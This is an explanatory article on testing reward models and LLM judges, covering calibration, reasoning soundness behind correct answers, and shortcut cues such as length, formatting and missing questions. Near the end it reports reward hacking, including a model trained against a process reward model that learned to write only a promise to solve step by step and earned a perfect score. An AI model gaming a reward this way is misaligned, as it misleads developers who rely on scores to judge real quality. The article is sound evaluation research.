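Both scorers have perfect accuracy, reciprocal rank and AUC on this question. T's correct answers are within 1 point of each other and at least 4 points above the wrong ones, so T meets both conditions. U meets the first condition because it ranks every correct answer above every wrong one. It fails the second because its correct answers are spread over 6 points, while the lowest of them is only 0.5 points above "brown".

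The second condition matters most in training. A model trained on U's scores would gain 6 points by switching from "violet" to "red" but only half a point by switching from "brown" to "violet". Training would therefore push it much harder to repeat one favoured answer than to avoid a wrong one. Malik and colleagues included the condition so that the reward for a correct answer would outweigh the pressure to give less varied answers.

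Results on Ties can differ sharply from overall results. Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B's RewardBench 2 average is 2.3 points higher than that of Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct-RM-RB2, a reward model trained by Malik and colleagues, but it scores 72.9% on Ties compared with the latter's 88.3%. Coarse ratings cause trouble when a judge has to pick one answer, but they can help on Ties. If a judge gives every correct colour a 10 and every wrong one a 1, the correct answers have zero spread.

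### Deciding whether to accept an answer

A chatbot that drafts several replies may need to decide whether the best one is good enough to send. The simplest rule is to accept any reply that scores above a fixed cutoff. Even a scorer that ranks every candidate set perfectly may have no cutoff at which this rule works, as in the following invented example.

| Question | Correct answer | Flawed answers |
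|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.1 | 8.3, 7.9, 7.0 |
| 2 | 5.0 | 4.1, 3.6, 2.2 |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.6, 1.1, 0.3 |

The scorer picks the correct answer every time, so its accuracy is 100%. A threshold of 2.4 accepts all three correct answers but also five of the nine flawed ones. Rejecting every flawed answer requires a threshold above 8.3, which also rejects two of the three correct answers.

The way developers usually train reward models allows this to happen. Under the standard Bradley–Terry model, the probability that people prefer answer A to answer B is

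P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)),

where r_A and r_B are the two scores. Only the difference counts. In the first question, the correct answer leads the best flawed one by 9.1 − 8.3 = 0.8, which gives a probability of 69%. In the third, the lead is 2.4 − 1.6 = 0.8, which gives the same 69%. Adding any constant to all the scores for one question leaves the training objective unchanged, so training on comparisons does not fix a common zero point across questions. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) accordingly warns against interpreting a raw reward score as an absolute measure of quality.

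A tester can detect the problem by calculating AUC both within questions and across them. Within each question in the table, AUC is 100%. If the tester pools all twelve answers and compares every correct answer with every flawed one, including those from other questions, the correct answer ranks higher in only 19 of 27 pairs, or 70%. With many questions and larger differences between their typical scores, the pooled AUC would approach 50%. A paper that reports an AUC should therefore specify which version it uses. ExpertMath uses AUC within questions, which does not show whether a single threshold would work across them.

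One test in the same paper depends on scores being comparable between problems. The researchers trained a simple classifier to predict from a solution's score whether it was correct, which amounts to finding the best single cut-off. With Qwen3-235B, the classifier was right 66.7% of the time using the judge's ratings, 72.7% using utility and 79.7% using both. The judge's ratings were bunched near 10, which made it hard for a cut-off to separate correct solutions from incorrect ones.

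Many applications need a probability instead of a cut-off. A scorer is calibrated if its scores match how often answers are correct, so that about 80% of the answers it scores at 0.8 are correct. Calibration and ranking are separate abilities. If one answer in each set of four is correct, a scorer that gives every answer 0.25 is perfectly calibrated but can't distinguish the correct answer from the others.

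*The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) recommends adding a calibration layer that converts reward scores into probabilities. If the layer uses only the score and always maps higher scores to higher probabilities, the flawed answer in the example above, at 8.3, will still get a higher probability than the correct answer, at 2.4. To rank the correct answer first, the layer would also need information about the question.

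*Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling* (Rho and Lee, 2025) supplies that information during training. Annotators can choose one of the answers or reject them all, and rejection has a fixed score of 0. An answer's score R represents how strongly people prefer it to rejecting all the answers. At R = 2, the model predicts that a person would choose the answer over rejection 88% of the time, and at R = −1 only 27%. An answer counts as acceptable if its score is above zero. In the table, this would be like subtracting 8.7 from the first row, 4.5 from the second and 2.0 from the third, which would make every correct answer's score positive and every flawed answer's score negative.

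Rho and Lee generate answers in small batches, stop when one reaches the threshold, and pass the question to a person if none does. In their experiments, this method let through 70% fewer unacceptable answers than ordinary best-of-N selection. The number that ordinary selection let through more than doubled as N rose from 1 to 32. A threshold that works for single answers may therefore be too low for the best of 32.

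A standard choice test would not detect any of this. Testers could add candidate sets in which every answer is flawed, then count how often the scorer rejects every answer in these sets and how often it rejects a correct answer in the ordinary sets.

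## Testing for sound reasoning when the final answer is right

A scorer can pass many choice tests without checking any of the reasoning. In the baker's problem, it can compute the answer, 3 bags, and give its highest score to a candidate that ends in 3, which eliminates B and D. Only candidate C, which reaches 3 by adding trays to dozens, has to be rejected by checking the steps, and many test sets contain no candidate like it.

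*The Answer Is Not the Argument* (Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues, 2026) collected 237 solutions to 79 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions, and labelled whether each final answer was right and where the first false step, if any, occurred. Of these solutions, 130 were right throughout, 83 had a wrong answer, and 24 had a right answer but a false step somewhere. A checker that only compares the final answer with the key would flag the 83 but miss the 24, catching 78% of the flawed solutions. It would also pass every solution that was right throughout, so its balanced accuracy (the average of those two rates) would be 88.8%. Fable 5 reached 84.4%, the best of eight language models that read the full solutions without a key.

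On solutions with right final answers, the eight models averaged 58.6%, where guessing gives 50%. Giving them the answer key raised their average over all solutions from 63.7% to 79.6%, but their average on solutions with right answers rose only to 59.7%, so nearly all the improvement came from checking the final answer.

### How often a right answer hides bad reasoning

*ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) provides the best-known figures. Annotators with doctoral-level training in mathematics looked for the earliest error in solutions by twelve open models from the Qwen and Llama families. Among solutions with a correct final answer, they found errors in 3.5% on the primary-school problems of GSM8K, 18.8% on MATH, 32.2% on OlympiadBench and 51.8% on Omni-MATH, which also has olympiad-level problems. The error rate rose with difficulty for every model, and no model stood out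 as much worse than the rest.

More recent models may do better. In the physics study, 24 of the 154 right answers (16%) from GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro contained a false step. But the two studies used different subjects and rules for counting errors. Zheng and colleagues counted a missing justification as an error if it affected the solution's validity, while Yeadon and colleagues did not count omitted proofs.

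Most of the 24 errors were also harmless. Eight were in lines of reasoning that the model abandoned or corrected, seven were in side remarks, and seven were slips in calculation or algebra that did not change the answer. Only two undermined the argument for the answer. One of these was in a response to a question about whether a violin's resonance frequency rises or falls when a mute is fitted to the bridge. The model argued that the amplitude falls and answered "down". The frequency does fall, but it falls because the mute adds mass.

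*Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025) sorts such cases in mathematics into four types. In the first, the reasoning contains an error that doesn't affect the answer. In the second, the model assumes something unproven that happens to be true. In the third, an unsound method gives the right number by coincidence, as candidate C's does. In the fourth, called a "miracle step", the derivation breaks down and the model then writes the correct expression without deriving it.

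Training a model on final answers alone can make it more common for correct answers to come with reasoning that doesn't support them. In *Prioritizing the Best*, Jia, Zhang and Jiang (2026) trained a model that reasons about images, basing the reward only on whether the final answer was correct. Its accuracy rose from 49.0% to 53.6%, but the share of questions it answered correctly with reasoning that supported the answer barely moved, from 47.3% to 47.4%. Correct answers without supporting reasoning therefore rose from 1.7% of questions to 6.2%. In one case the reasoning led to −11 but the final answer was 10, which was correct, so the model would have received the full reward.

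### When the verdict on reasoning follows the answer

Having experts judge the reasoning may not solve the problem. In *ENGTRACE*, Gull, Safder and colleagues (2025) had five language models each answer 60 engineering problems, which gave 300 responses. For each response, three experts in the relevant branch of engineering labelled every step, the final answer and the overall soundness of the reasoning.

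The correctness of the final answer predicted the soundness verdict with an AUC of 0.974. A scorer that checked only the answer would therefore have looked almost perfect at judging reasoning, leaving very little room for a better one to score higher. Gull and colleagues concluded that they could not use the verdict to distinguish between reasoning evaluators, and compared them on individual steps and intermediate results instead.

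The close match probably has to do with the kind of problem, since the wrong formula in an engineering calculation usually gives the wrong number. Of the 178 incorrect steps that the experts found behind correct answers, 175 were calculation slips. In a larger test of eleven models, a program recalculated the arithmetic shown in each response and flagged at least one slip in 0.6% to 23.2% of correct answers, depending on the model. The model with the highest rate also wrote out the most arithmetic, which gave the program more to check.

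Conceptual errors were rare in responses with correct answers, so the team planted some by misstating a rule or formula in each of 60 clean responses without changing any numbers. None of the four LLM judges flagged more than about a third of the altered steps as errors. Process reward models instead raised too many false alarms. The best one ranked steps well overall, with an AUC of 0.825, but three out of four of its flags in responses with correct answers were wrong.

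### Sets in which every answer is right

The solution is to use candidates that all reach the right final answer, but only some of them through sound reasoning. The scorer then can't choose between them by solving the problem and comparing answers.

In *Evaluating Mathematical Reasoning Beyond Accuracy*, Xia, Li and colleagues (2024) built an early dataset of this kind, MR-MATH. It has 159 solutions with correct final answers, 83 of which contain a wrong step. Two versions of ROSCOE, the suite of reasoning metrics that Golovneva and colleagues had tested on edited chains, reached AUCs of 49.6% and 57.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. The best model that Xia and colleagues trained on human step labels reached 90.8%. These AUCs come from comparing solutions to different problems, so they don't measure how often a scorer would pick the sound solution to a given problem.

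To test whether a scorer picks sound reasoning, a tester collects several answers to one question that all reach the correct final answer, then checks the reasoning in the one the scorer ranks highest. Schumann and Riezler (2025) ran this test in *Boosting Process-Correct CoT Reasoning by Modeling Solvability of Multiple-Choice QA*. They call the result process accuracy, the share of correct answers whose reasoning is also correct. Here it counts only the answers the scorer picked.

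The test used multiple-choice versions of three maths datasets, AQuA, MATH and GSM8K, with 200 questions from each. Llama 3 models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters wrote 32 solutions per question. The candidates were the 6 to 32 solutions that reached the correct answer. GPT-4.1, which had the answer key, judged whether the chosen solution was sound. It agreed with human verdicts on 97% of a separate set of 200 solutions.

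| Way of choosing | AQuA, 1B | MATH, 1B | GSM8K, 1B | AQuA, 8B | MATH, 8B | GSM8K, 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect choice (oracle) | 79.5% | 80.0% | 93.5% | 96.0% | 92.0% | 98.0% |
| Random choice | 47.0% | 45.7% | 66.0% | 81.5% | 63.3% | 90.2% |
| Shortest solution | 47.0% | 51.5% | 65.0% | 87.0% | 75.0% | 94.0% |
| Longest solution | 26.0% | 27.0% | 47.5% | 53.0% | 36.0% | 61.5% |
| Answer confidence at the end | 57.5% | 48.5% | 76.5% | 84.0% | 73.5% | 92.0% |
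| CoPS | 52.0% | 54.5% | 69.5% | 61.5% | 49.5% | 72.5% |
| Faithfulness metric | 37.5% | 39.5% | 58.0% | 71.0% | 56.0% | 87.0% |
| Outcome reward model | 67.3% | 64.5% | 87.8% | 90.3% | 81.0% | 95.7% |
| Adjusted reward model | 70.0% | 65.7% | 88.7% | 92.0% | 83.5% | 96.2% |

CoPS and the faithfulness metric both depend on early answer probing. After each step, the software makes the model choose an option and records the probability of the correct one. CoPS gives higher scores to solutions in which this probability is high on average and rises from step to step. The faithfulness metric scores solutions higher when the probability stays low until late, on the assumption that the model then needed the written reasoning to reach its answer. Answer confidence is the probability of the correct option at the end.

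The simple method beat the faithfulness metric in all six columns and beat CoPS in every column except MATH with the smaller model. The faithfulness metric did worse than random choice in all six columns, and CoPS did so in all three columns for the larger model. However, the faithfulness metric is meant to show whether the written reasoning matches what goes on inside the model, not whether the reasoning is correct. A sound solution may well make the answer predictable early on, and the metric would give it a lower score for that.

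Even the winner, answer confidence, did worse than picking the shortest solution in four of the six columns, including all three for the larger model, although with 200 questions the smaller gaps may be noise. Longer solutions have more steps that can go wrong, so length is a real clue to soundness, but a scorer can use it without checking any of the steps. Giving every candidate the same final answer prevents a scorer from relying on the answer but still lets it rely on length.

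The reward models did best. The ordinary one was trained only on whether answers were correct, using solutions to 97,500 AQuA training questions. The adjusted one was trained with lower labels for correct answers that look like lucky guesses. Instead of the usual 1, a correct answer's label is the estimated probability that the model that writes the solutions has a true success rate better than guessing on that question. With five options and 32 solutions, this probability is about 8% if 3 solutions reach the correct answer and about 99% if 12 do.

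This adjustment raised process accuracy by 0.5 to 2.7 points. But when the candidates included both right and wrong answers, the ordinary reward model was better at picking a right one. Schumann and Riezler suggest using the ordinary model to find the answer and the adjusted one to choose among the solutions that reach it.

### Ranking by complete justification

Outside mathematics, a right decision with a poor justification can have practical consequences. For example, an insurer might rightly reject a claim but give the wrong grounds. *RGDT-Bench* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tests this kind of decision, in which a model applies written rules to the facts of a case. Its tasks involve policies, contracts, regulations and basketball transactions.

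Six language models answered 904 prompts sixteen times each. Another language model extracted the statements from each response, and a program compared them with a reference. A justification counts as complete if the final decision is right and the response applies the required rules, judges every required condition correctly, has the necessary evidence and combines the conditions properly. In one example, two responses correctly reject a claim under a policy, but only the second has a complete justification. The first cites a missed deadline and overlooks a valid waiver, while the second recognises the waiver and rejects the claim because the policy doesn't cover it.

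On average, 40.2% of the correct decisions had an incomplete justification, ranging from 24.8% to 76.7% across models. Instructing the models to cover every condition lowered the average by only one or two percentage points. But an incomplete justification can still be sound. For example, if a claim must meet three conditions, failing the first is enough to reject it, but a response that gives only that reason may still count as incomplete because it leaves out the other two.

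The team then tested how well eighteen existing scorers could tell complete justifications from incomplete ones. The best AUC was 70.5% when right and wrong decisions were mixed, but 57.3% among correct decisions only. They also trained three reward models from the same base model. The first was given only the final decision and trained to predict whether it was correct. The second had the same training goal but was also given the reasoning. The third was given the reasoning and trained to predict whether the justification was complete.

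On the mixed responses, the first reward model had a completeness AUC of 67.3%, higher than fourteen of the eighteen existing scorers, even though it was never given a justification. It did have the advantage of training on the benchmark's own tasks. Among responses with correct decisions, its AUC fell to 51.9%, compared with 58.9% for the second model and 69.2% for the third.

Those AUCs compare responses to different questions. The next table shows how well the three models ranked the sixteen responses to a single prompt. Precision at k is the share of complete justifications among the k highest-scored responses, so precision at 1 is choice-ranking accuracy with completeness as the standard.

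| Scorer | AUC within questions | Precision at 1, all sets | Precision at 1, sets with both kinds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 50.0% | 51.0% | 53.5% |
| Sees the decision only | 60.8% | 56.3% | 60.5% |
| Sees the reasoning, learned correctness | 64.5% | 59.5% | 69.3% |
| Sees the reasoning, learned completeness | 68.3% | 60.7% | 71.5% |

Training on completeness labels beat training on correctness by 3.8 points of AUC here, compared with 10.4 points in the comparison across questions. At the top of the ranking, the lead was only 1.2 points. The lead in precision stayed between 0.9 and 1.3 points for k of 1, 2, 4 and 8. It must be zero at 16, because every scorer then keeps all the responses.

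One reason may be that these sets still include responses with wrong decisions, which count as incomplete. The first model beats random choice even though it isn't given the reasoning. It has no basis for separating two responses that make the same decision, so its lead must come from detecting wrong ones. A stricter test would remove responses with wrong decisions before ranking the rest. Jia and colleagues do this in training, where a judge ranks only the responses that pass the answer check.

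### What these sets cost

Labeling reasoning takes a lot of expert work. Zheng and colleagues assigned three experts to each solution, added up to two more if they disagreed, and still discarded about 30% of the solutions. The annotators struggled even to check solutions to the hardest problems, so the researchers gave them reference solutions. *LSR-Ben* (2026), which covers science and logic, also used three annotators per solution and discarded about 15%. Like other agreement filters, discarding disputed solutions probably removes some of the subtlest errors from the data.

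Flawed solutions with right answers can also be rare. *A Reference-Free Score for Detecting Silent Reasoning Failures in Large Language Models* (2026) doubles its planned labelling from 1,200 responses to 2,400 because, if one in ten were of this kind, 1,200 would yield only about 120. Choice-ranking makes the shortage worse because the flawed solutions must all answer the same question. If one in ten solutions with a correct answer has flawed reasoning, a tester who wants three flawed candidates for a question has to label 30 such solutions on average. Harder questions yield flawed candidates faster, but testing only on them gives little evidence of how a metric performs on easy questions.

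Annotators who know that an answer is right may also read its reasoning too generously. *Locally Sound, Globally Insufficient* (2026) had annotators judge the steps of 2,598 responses with both the submitted answer and the correct one hidden. Two people labelled each response, and they agreed 89.9% of the time on whether all its steps were sound. In a pilot for the physics study, pairs of annotators agreed 86% of the time on whether a solution contained an error, but only 43% of the time on the exact step. An advantage of the choice test is that it only requires annotators to judge whether a solution contains an error.

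People also disagree about what counts as a flaw. Schumann and Riezler checked their judge on data that includes a problem about a uniform with a $25 hat, a $75 jacket and trousers that cost the average of the two. One solution calls 25 + 75 = 100 the average, then halves it in the next step and gets the right price. The human annotator accepted this, but GPT-4.1 rejected it because 100 is the sum, not the average.

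Missing steps cause even more disagreement. Lee and Hockenmaier distinguish validity, whether a step is correct, from coherence, whether the earlier steps establish what it depends on. Removing a step from a correct solution can leave the next one valid but incoherent, and how much a writer may leave out depends on the reader. Scorers can also be inconsistent about missing steps. In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (2026), GPT-5 Mini graded a proof that a human had given 1 point out of 7. Under one prompt, it described an inequality as "asserted without clear derivation". Under a fuller prompt with a rubric, it called the same inequality "clear and valid" and gave the proof full marks in all sixteen attempts.

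The opposite mistake is to treat a false statement as a missing justification. An automatic grader in *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025) often did this, giving partial credit to proofs that relied on a false general claim. The tester's own cut-off also matters. *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (2026) counts only proofs with 7 points out of 7 as correct, and found that lowering the cut-off to 6 shifted the results of most of the models it tested as graders. A tester should state whether a solution with a small omission counts as fully correct, and preferably report the accuracy both ways.

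Some sets contain no sound candidate. The oracle row in the multiple-choice test shows that, with the smaller model on AQuA, even a perfect scorer would have failed on 20.5% of the questions for this reason. Dividing a scorer's accuracy by the oracle's gives its accuracy on the remaining questions, which is 88% for the adjusted reward model and 59% for random choice. The tester could instead drop such sets before the test, but they tend to come from the questions that are hardest for the model.

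Sets where nearly every candidate is sound are no more useful. On GSM8K with the larger model, random choice already scores 90.2% and a perfect scorer 98.0%, so a careful scorer can beat random choice by at most 7.8 points.

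## Choosing the right answer for the wrong reason

A scorer that picks the right answers may be relying on a shortcut, a cue that merely correlates with correctness in the test set, as brevity did in the maths part of RewardBench. Accuracy alone can't reveal a shortcut, because a correct pick counts the same however the scorer made it.

Testers look for shortcuts by changing the scorer's input. They can remove something needed for a proper check, such as the question, and see whether accuracy stays high. They can also change something that shouldn't matter, such as the formatting, and see whether accuracy falls.

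### Hiding the question

Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, tested how well reward models choose between maths solutions without seeing the problem. A language model wrote several solutions to each problem in four benchmarks, and a reward model picked one. The researchers then repeated the selection after removing or replacing parts of the reward model's input. The table gives the average accuracy of the chosen solutions for two of their set-ups.

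| Reward model's input | Qwen solutions, 16 per problem | Llama solutions, 8 per problem |
|---|---|---|
| No reward model | 64.4% | 24.8% |
| Question and full solution | 66.5% | 35.2% |
| Solution only | 66.1% | 32.2% |
| Solution with another problem's question | 65.4% | 24.0% |
| Question and second half of the solution | 65.5% | 32.2% |
| Question and first half of the solution | 64.6% | 32.6% |

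Hiding the question from the reward model reduced its gain on the Qwen solutions from 2.1 points to 1.7, so it kept about four fifths of its benefit. On the Llama solutions, where there was much more room for improvement, it kept 7.4 of 10.4 points, or 71%. The 0.4-point drop on the Qwen solutions may be noise, since hiding the question slightly improved the results on two of the four benchmarks.

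Xu and colleagues report that pairing solutions with the wrong question does the most damage. This is clearly true for the Llama solutions, where using the reward model became slightly worse than using none. For the Qwen solutions in the table, cutting off the second half of each solution did more harm.

The paper concludes that reward models mainly assess whether a solution is coherent, not whether it follows from the question. The results support a weaker claim, because many errors are visible without the question. In the baker's problem, candidate B equates 4 dozen with 42, and candidate C adds trays to dozens. A careful reader could reject both without seeing the question. Solutions also tend to repeat the question's numbers, which lets a reader reconstruct much of it. The reward models must also have used the question to some extent, because replacing it with the wrong one made a difference.

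The experiment does show that a good score on ordinary maths solutions is weak evidence that a scorer checks them against the question. A better test would include a candidate that correctly solves a slightly different problem. Suppose the baker's set had a fifth candidate in which she sells 24 rolls instead of 30: "48 − 24 = 24. 24 ÷ 6 = 4. She fills 4 bags." Every calculation is right, so the error can be found only by comparing the solution with the question.

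*RMGAP* (2026) builds this requirement into the whole test. Each set has four answers in different styles, and a language model writes a prompt to suit each one. For example, a terse, formal definition of armed robbery goes with a request for a precise legal definition, and a chatty one goes with a request for an explanation to teenagers. The answers stay the same, but the best one changes with the prompt. A scorer that ignores the prompt always ranks them the same way, so it gets each pair right under one answer's prompt and wrong under the other's, for a pairwise accuracy of 50%. Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B scores 70.0% and the older Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B scores 64.7%, so both use the prompt, but not very reliably. These prompts ask for different styles, so the results don't show how well either model checks a maths solution against its question.

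To report a hidden-question test on labelled candidate sets, a tester can calculate how much of the accuracy above chance remains:

share kept = (A_hidden − chance) / (A_full − chance).

A scorer whose accuracy on sets of four falls from 80% to 55% when the question is left empty keeps (55 − 25) / (80 − 25), or about 55%, of its advantage over guessing. But accuracy may fall simply because the scorer never saw an empty question in training. In *Poolwise*, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) also rescore answers under a fixed generic instruction, which removes the question's information but keeps the input in its usual form.

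### Answering from the options alone

A judge that reads all the candidates together can also use the differences between them as clues. Language models are good at using such clues in ordinary multiple-choice tests. Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025), in *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, gave twelve models only the answer options for 1,000 questions from each of three benchmarks. All did well above chance. GPT-5 got 55.7% on ARC, a school science test that usually has four options.

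The researchers read 180 of the models' written explanations and found that some relied on superficial cues. In one case, the options for demonstrating a heat-producing reaction were a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan and a glass bottle. Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly picked the engine, but only because it was the one item not found in a kitchen. When the researchers replaced the engine with a gas stove, the model picked the glass bottle instead.

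In more impressive explanations, models ruled out options that were false in themselves, or guessed the missing question and answered it. On ARC, when a model guessed a question, its guess matched the real one 83% of the time if its answer was right and 9% of the time if its answer was wrong. Balepur and colleagues therefore argue that answering correctly without the question isn't always a flaw, since models can do it by using the knowledge the test is meant to measure. The written explanations may not fully reflect how the models chose, though they passed several standard checks.

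The same thing can happen when a model writes the answer sets, particularly if it makes the flawed answers by editing the correct one. Suppose the request is to describe the first crewed Moon landing, and a model makes three flawed answers by changing one detail in each.

| Candidate | Mission | Year | Astronauts who landed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (correct) | Apollo 11 | 1969 | Two |
| 2 | Apollo 13 | 1969 | Two |
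| 3 | Apollo 11 | 1968 | Two |
| 4 | Apollo 11 | 1969 | Three |

Every detail in candidate 1 appears in three of the four answers, while each of the other answers contains one detail found nowhere else. A judge can pick candidate 1 by choosing the most common version of each detail, without knowing anything about space travel.

Sets of natural errors can contain the opposite clue. If three flawed solutions share the same wrong result, the correct solution is the only one with a different result. A judge that learned to pick the outlier would do well on the test but badly in best-of-N selection, where the most common result is often right.

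Reward models that score each answer alone can't compare candidates, but they can still respond to traces that the generating model leaves in each text. A tester can separate clues that come from comparing candidates from clues within a single text by hiding the question and running a judge twice, once with all the candidates together and once with each alone. If the judge succeeds only when the candidates are presented together, the clues come from comparing them.

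### When the wrong answer looks better

*RM-BENCH* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) measures how far style can override correctness. The scorer compares each version of the correct answer (concise, detailed or formatted) with each version of a subtly flawed one, for nine comparisons per prompt. Both answers have the same style in the three "normal" comparisons, the correct answer has the more elaborate style in the three "easy" ones, and the flawed answer has the more elaborate style in the three "hard" ones.

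One set of answers explains the Schrödinger's cat thought experiment. A reward model gave 4.48 to a correct sentence and 4.47 to a copy made wrong by changing "superposition" to "entanglement". It gave 4.66 to a longer version of the wrong sentence.

The table gives results for three of the nearly 40 scorers in the study and for an imaginary scorer that always prefers the more elaborate answer and guesses when the styles match.

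| Scorer | Easy | Normal | Hard | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 89.0% | 74.7% | 46.6% | 70.1% |
| Nemotron-340B-Reward | 81.0% | 71.4% | 56.1% | 69.5% |
| SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct | 57.5% | 67.6% | 69.4% | 64.8% |
| Style only (imaginary) | 100% | 50% | 0% | 50% |

The averages don't show that Skywork and SOLAR have opposite biases. Skywork had the best average, but it did worse than guessing when the flawed answer looked better. On hard maths comparisons it scored 28.4%, so it ranked the wrong solution higher more than 70% of the time. SOLAR did best when the correct answer was the plainer one.

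Because each style appears equally often on both sides, a preference for style can't raise the average above 50%. The gap between easy and hard accuracy measures how strongly style affects the scorer. For Skywork, the gap is 42 points.

These results are now out of date, at least for maths. In *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) report that a judge that writes out its reasons before choosing averages 95.9% on the same maths comparisons. The average weights easy, normal and hard comparisons equally, so the judge's accuracy on the hard ones must be at least 3 × 95.9 − 200 = 87.7%, which is what it would be if the judge got every easy and normal one right.

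### Rewriting the candidates

In RewardBench's maths problems, formatting as well as length can accidentally reveal which solution is correct. Every correct solution has its final answer in a LaTeX box, a standard way of marking results, while every flawed one has it under the heading "# Answer". When *reWordBench* swapped the two formats, accuracy fell from above 95% to as low as 73%.

The swap leaves the mathematics unchanged, so the scorer must have based many of its original choices on formatting. But after the swap, the formatting cue favors the wrong answer, so 73% underestimates how well the scorer checks mathematics. Putting both answers in the same format would show how well it does without that cue.

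The full benchmark includes 28 kinds of rewrite, among them typos and paraphrases. A harsher one adds the comment "bad" after every line of a correct program and "good" after every line of a flawed one, without changing what either program does. The next table shows the results for a conventional reward model that the researchers trained.

| Category | Original accuracy | After rewriting | Drop from paraphrasing alone |
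|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6% | 78.3% | 5.0 points |
| Difficult chat | 70.6% | 54.1% | 6.6 points |
| Safety | 84.6% | 75.3% | 11.8 points |
| Maths and code | 86.6% | 65.9% | 4.9 points |

Not all of this drop comes from shortcuts. One rewrite encodes the prompt by shifting each letter 13 places in the alphabet, and a reward model that fails on it may be unable to decode the prompt. The drops from paraphrasing are better evidence of shortcuts because the text stays readable, although an automatic paraphrase can occasionally change the meaning. Outside safety, the paraphrasing drops are much smaller than the overall drops.

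The rewrites also change which scorer ranks first. Of the seven leading reward models in the study that score answers directly, the one with the highest original accuracy lost its lead under 18 of the 28 rewrites. A developer choosing between models with similar scores could therefore pick the wrong one by relying on the original wording alone.

Training a reward model to give an answer and its paraphrase similar scores can reduce the problem. When the researchers did this, rewriting the difficult chat pairs lowered their model's accuracy by 8.7 points instead of 16.6. Part of the improvement carried over to rewrites not used in training. The training lowered accuracy on the original pairs by 4.2 points but raised it on the rewritten ones by 3.6 points.

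### Fluent text with broken logic

A scorer can be robust to changes in wording and still fail to detect changes in logic. In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) tested two process reward models on both kinds of change. They had GPT-4o alter solutions from ProcessBench or the accompanying questions, then measured how much the scores changed. Scores run from 0 to 1, and the table gives the average changes.

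| Change | Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | Skywork-o1-Open-PRM-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Solution rephrased | −0.01 | −0.02 |
| Solution made wordier | −0.01 | −0.03 |
| False assumption inserted | −0.78 | −0.15 |
| Numbers in the question changed | −0.85 | −0.45 |
| Question replaced by an unrelated one | −0.32 | −0.20 |
| Question removed | −0.07 | −0.20 |

Both models pass the wording tests easily. Changing the numbers in the question lowers both scores a lot, so these models compare a solution with its question. Strangely, replacing the whole question lowers them less. With Qwen, the score for a sound solution about a man's walk to work drops more when the distance in the question changes than when the question is replaced with one about the length of a rope.

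Inserting a false assumption barely changes Skywork's score, possibly because Skywork was trained to predict whether a solution will reach the right answer. A line such as "assuming that a and b are both greater than 20" may not change that answer. Qwen was trained to find the first wrong step, which suits this test better. But if "fully correct" means that every step is right, the tester needs a scorer that penalises the false assumption even when the final answer is unchanged.

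Average changes don't translate directly into choice-ranking accuracy. An average drop of 0.15 would rank the sound solution first every time if the drop were always that size. But Skywork's changes have a standard deviation of 0.30, and if they followed a normal distribution, the damaged version would score lower only about 69% of the time. Tiwari and colleagues also say that Skywork reliably penalises unrelated questions and that Qwen mostly misses them, but the averages in their table suggest the opposite.

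The same study shows why a test on ordinary solutions can underestimate how much a reward model relies on a shortcut. Rephrasing ordinary solutions had hardly changed the larger Skywork model's scores. The researchers then trained a small language model on contest problems, using only the score from a 1.5-billion-parameter version of Skywork as the reward. The score rose above 0.8 while the share of correct answers stayed below about 4%. Rephrasing the trained model's solutions to new problems lowered their average score from 0.64 to 0.47. The average had been 0.25 before training, so 43% of the gain came from wording.

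With Qwen as the reward, the language model learned to write only that it was going to solve the problem step by step. The sentence contains no mathematical error, and Qwen gave it a perfect score. A choice test could easily include an empty answer like this one as a candidate.

### Comparing a judge's reasons with people's reasons

LLM judges can explain their choices, so testers can examine their reasons as well as the choices themselves. Wang and colleagues developed a measure called rationale consistency, which is the share of people's reasons for a preference that the judge also gives.

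1. Human experts compare two answers to a request and explain which is better.
2. A language model breaks their explanation into separate, specific reasons and discards vague ones such as "better overall".
3. The judge reads the two answers, lists its five most important reasons and makes its choice.
4. Another language model matches the judge's reasons to the experts' reasons. Each reason can have only one partner, so a broad remark can't count several times, and each match gets a score from 0 to 1.
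5. The total match score, divided by the number of expert reasons, is the consistency for that item. The final figure is the average over all items.

The main dataset has 1,000 items from HelpSteer3, a collection of expert preferences. The items are split equally between general conversation, code, science and technical subjects, and multilingual requests, and each has three to seven expert reasons. A second set has 207 creative-writing items on which three annotators agreed.

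In one item, the task is to write advertisements of at most 100 characters for a game called Tips. OpenAI's o3 and o3-mini both picked the same answer as the experts. The experts had noticed that the losing answer never names the game and exceeds the limit. The explanation from o3 included both reasons and matched three of the four expert reasons, for a consistency of 75%. The explanation from o3-mini matched none of the four. It cited as strengths the winning answer's emoji and its heading, which said the ads were under 100 characters, but didn't include a check of their length.

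Among the 19 models in the study, o3-mini chose about as accurately as o3, but its rationale consistency was almost 50% lower. Gemini 3 Flash was also close to Gemini 3 Pro in accuracy but well below it in consistency. The best models reached a consistency of only about 0.4.

The ranking of the judges seems fairly robust. Replacing the model that does the matching hardly changed the scores, and the rankings on the main and creative-writing sets correlated at 0.85. The absolute scores are harder to interpret. A judge loses credit for leaving out an expert's reason even if its own reasons are valid, and it is unclear how poor a score of 0.4 is without knowing how well two experts would match each other. The judge may also have produced its stated reasons to justify an answer it had already chosen.

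Wang and colleagues call correct choices made for the wrong reasons "deceptive alignment". The phrase usually refers to a model that behaves well to hide different goals. Here, o3-mini seems to have used easier cues, and nothing in the results suggests that it was hiding anything.

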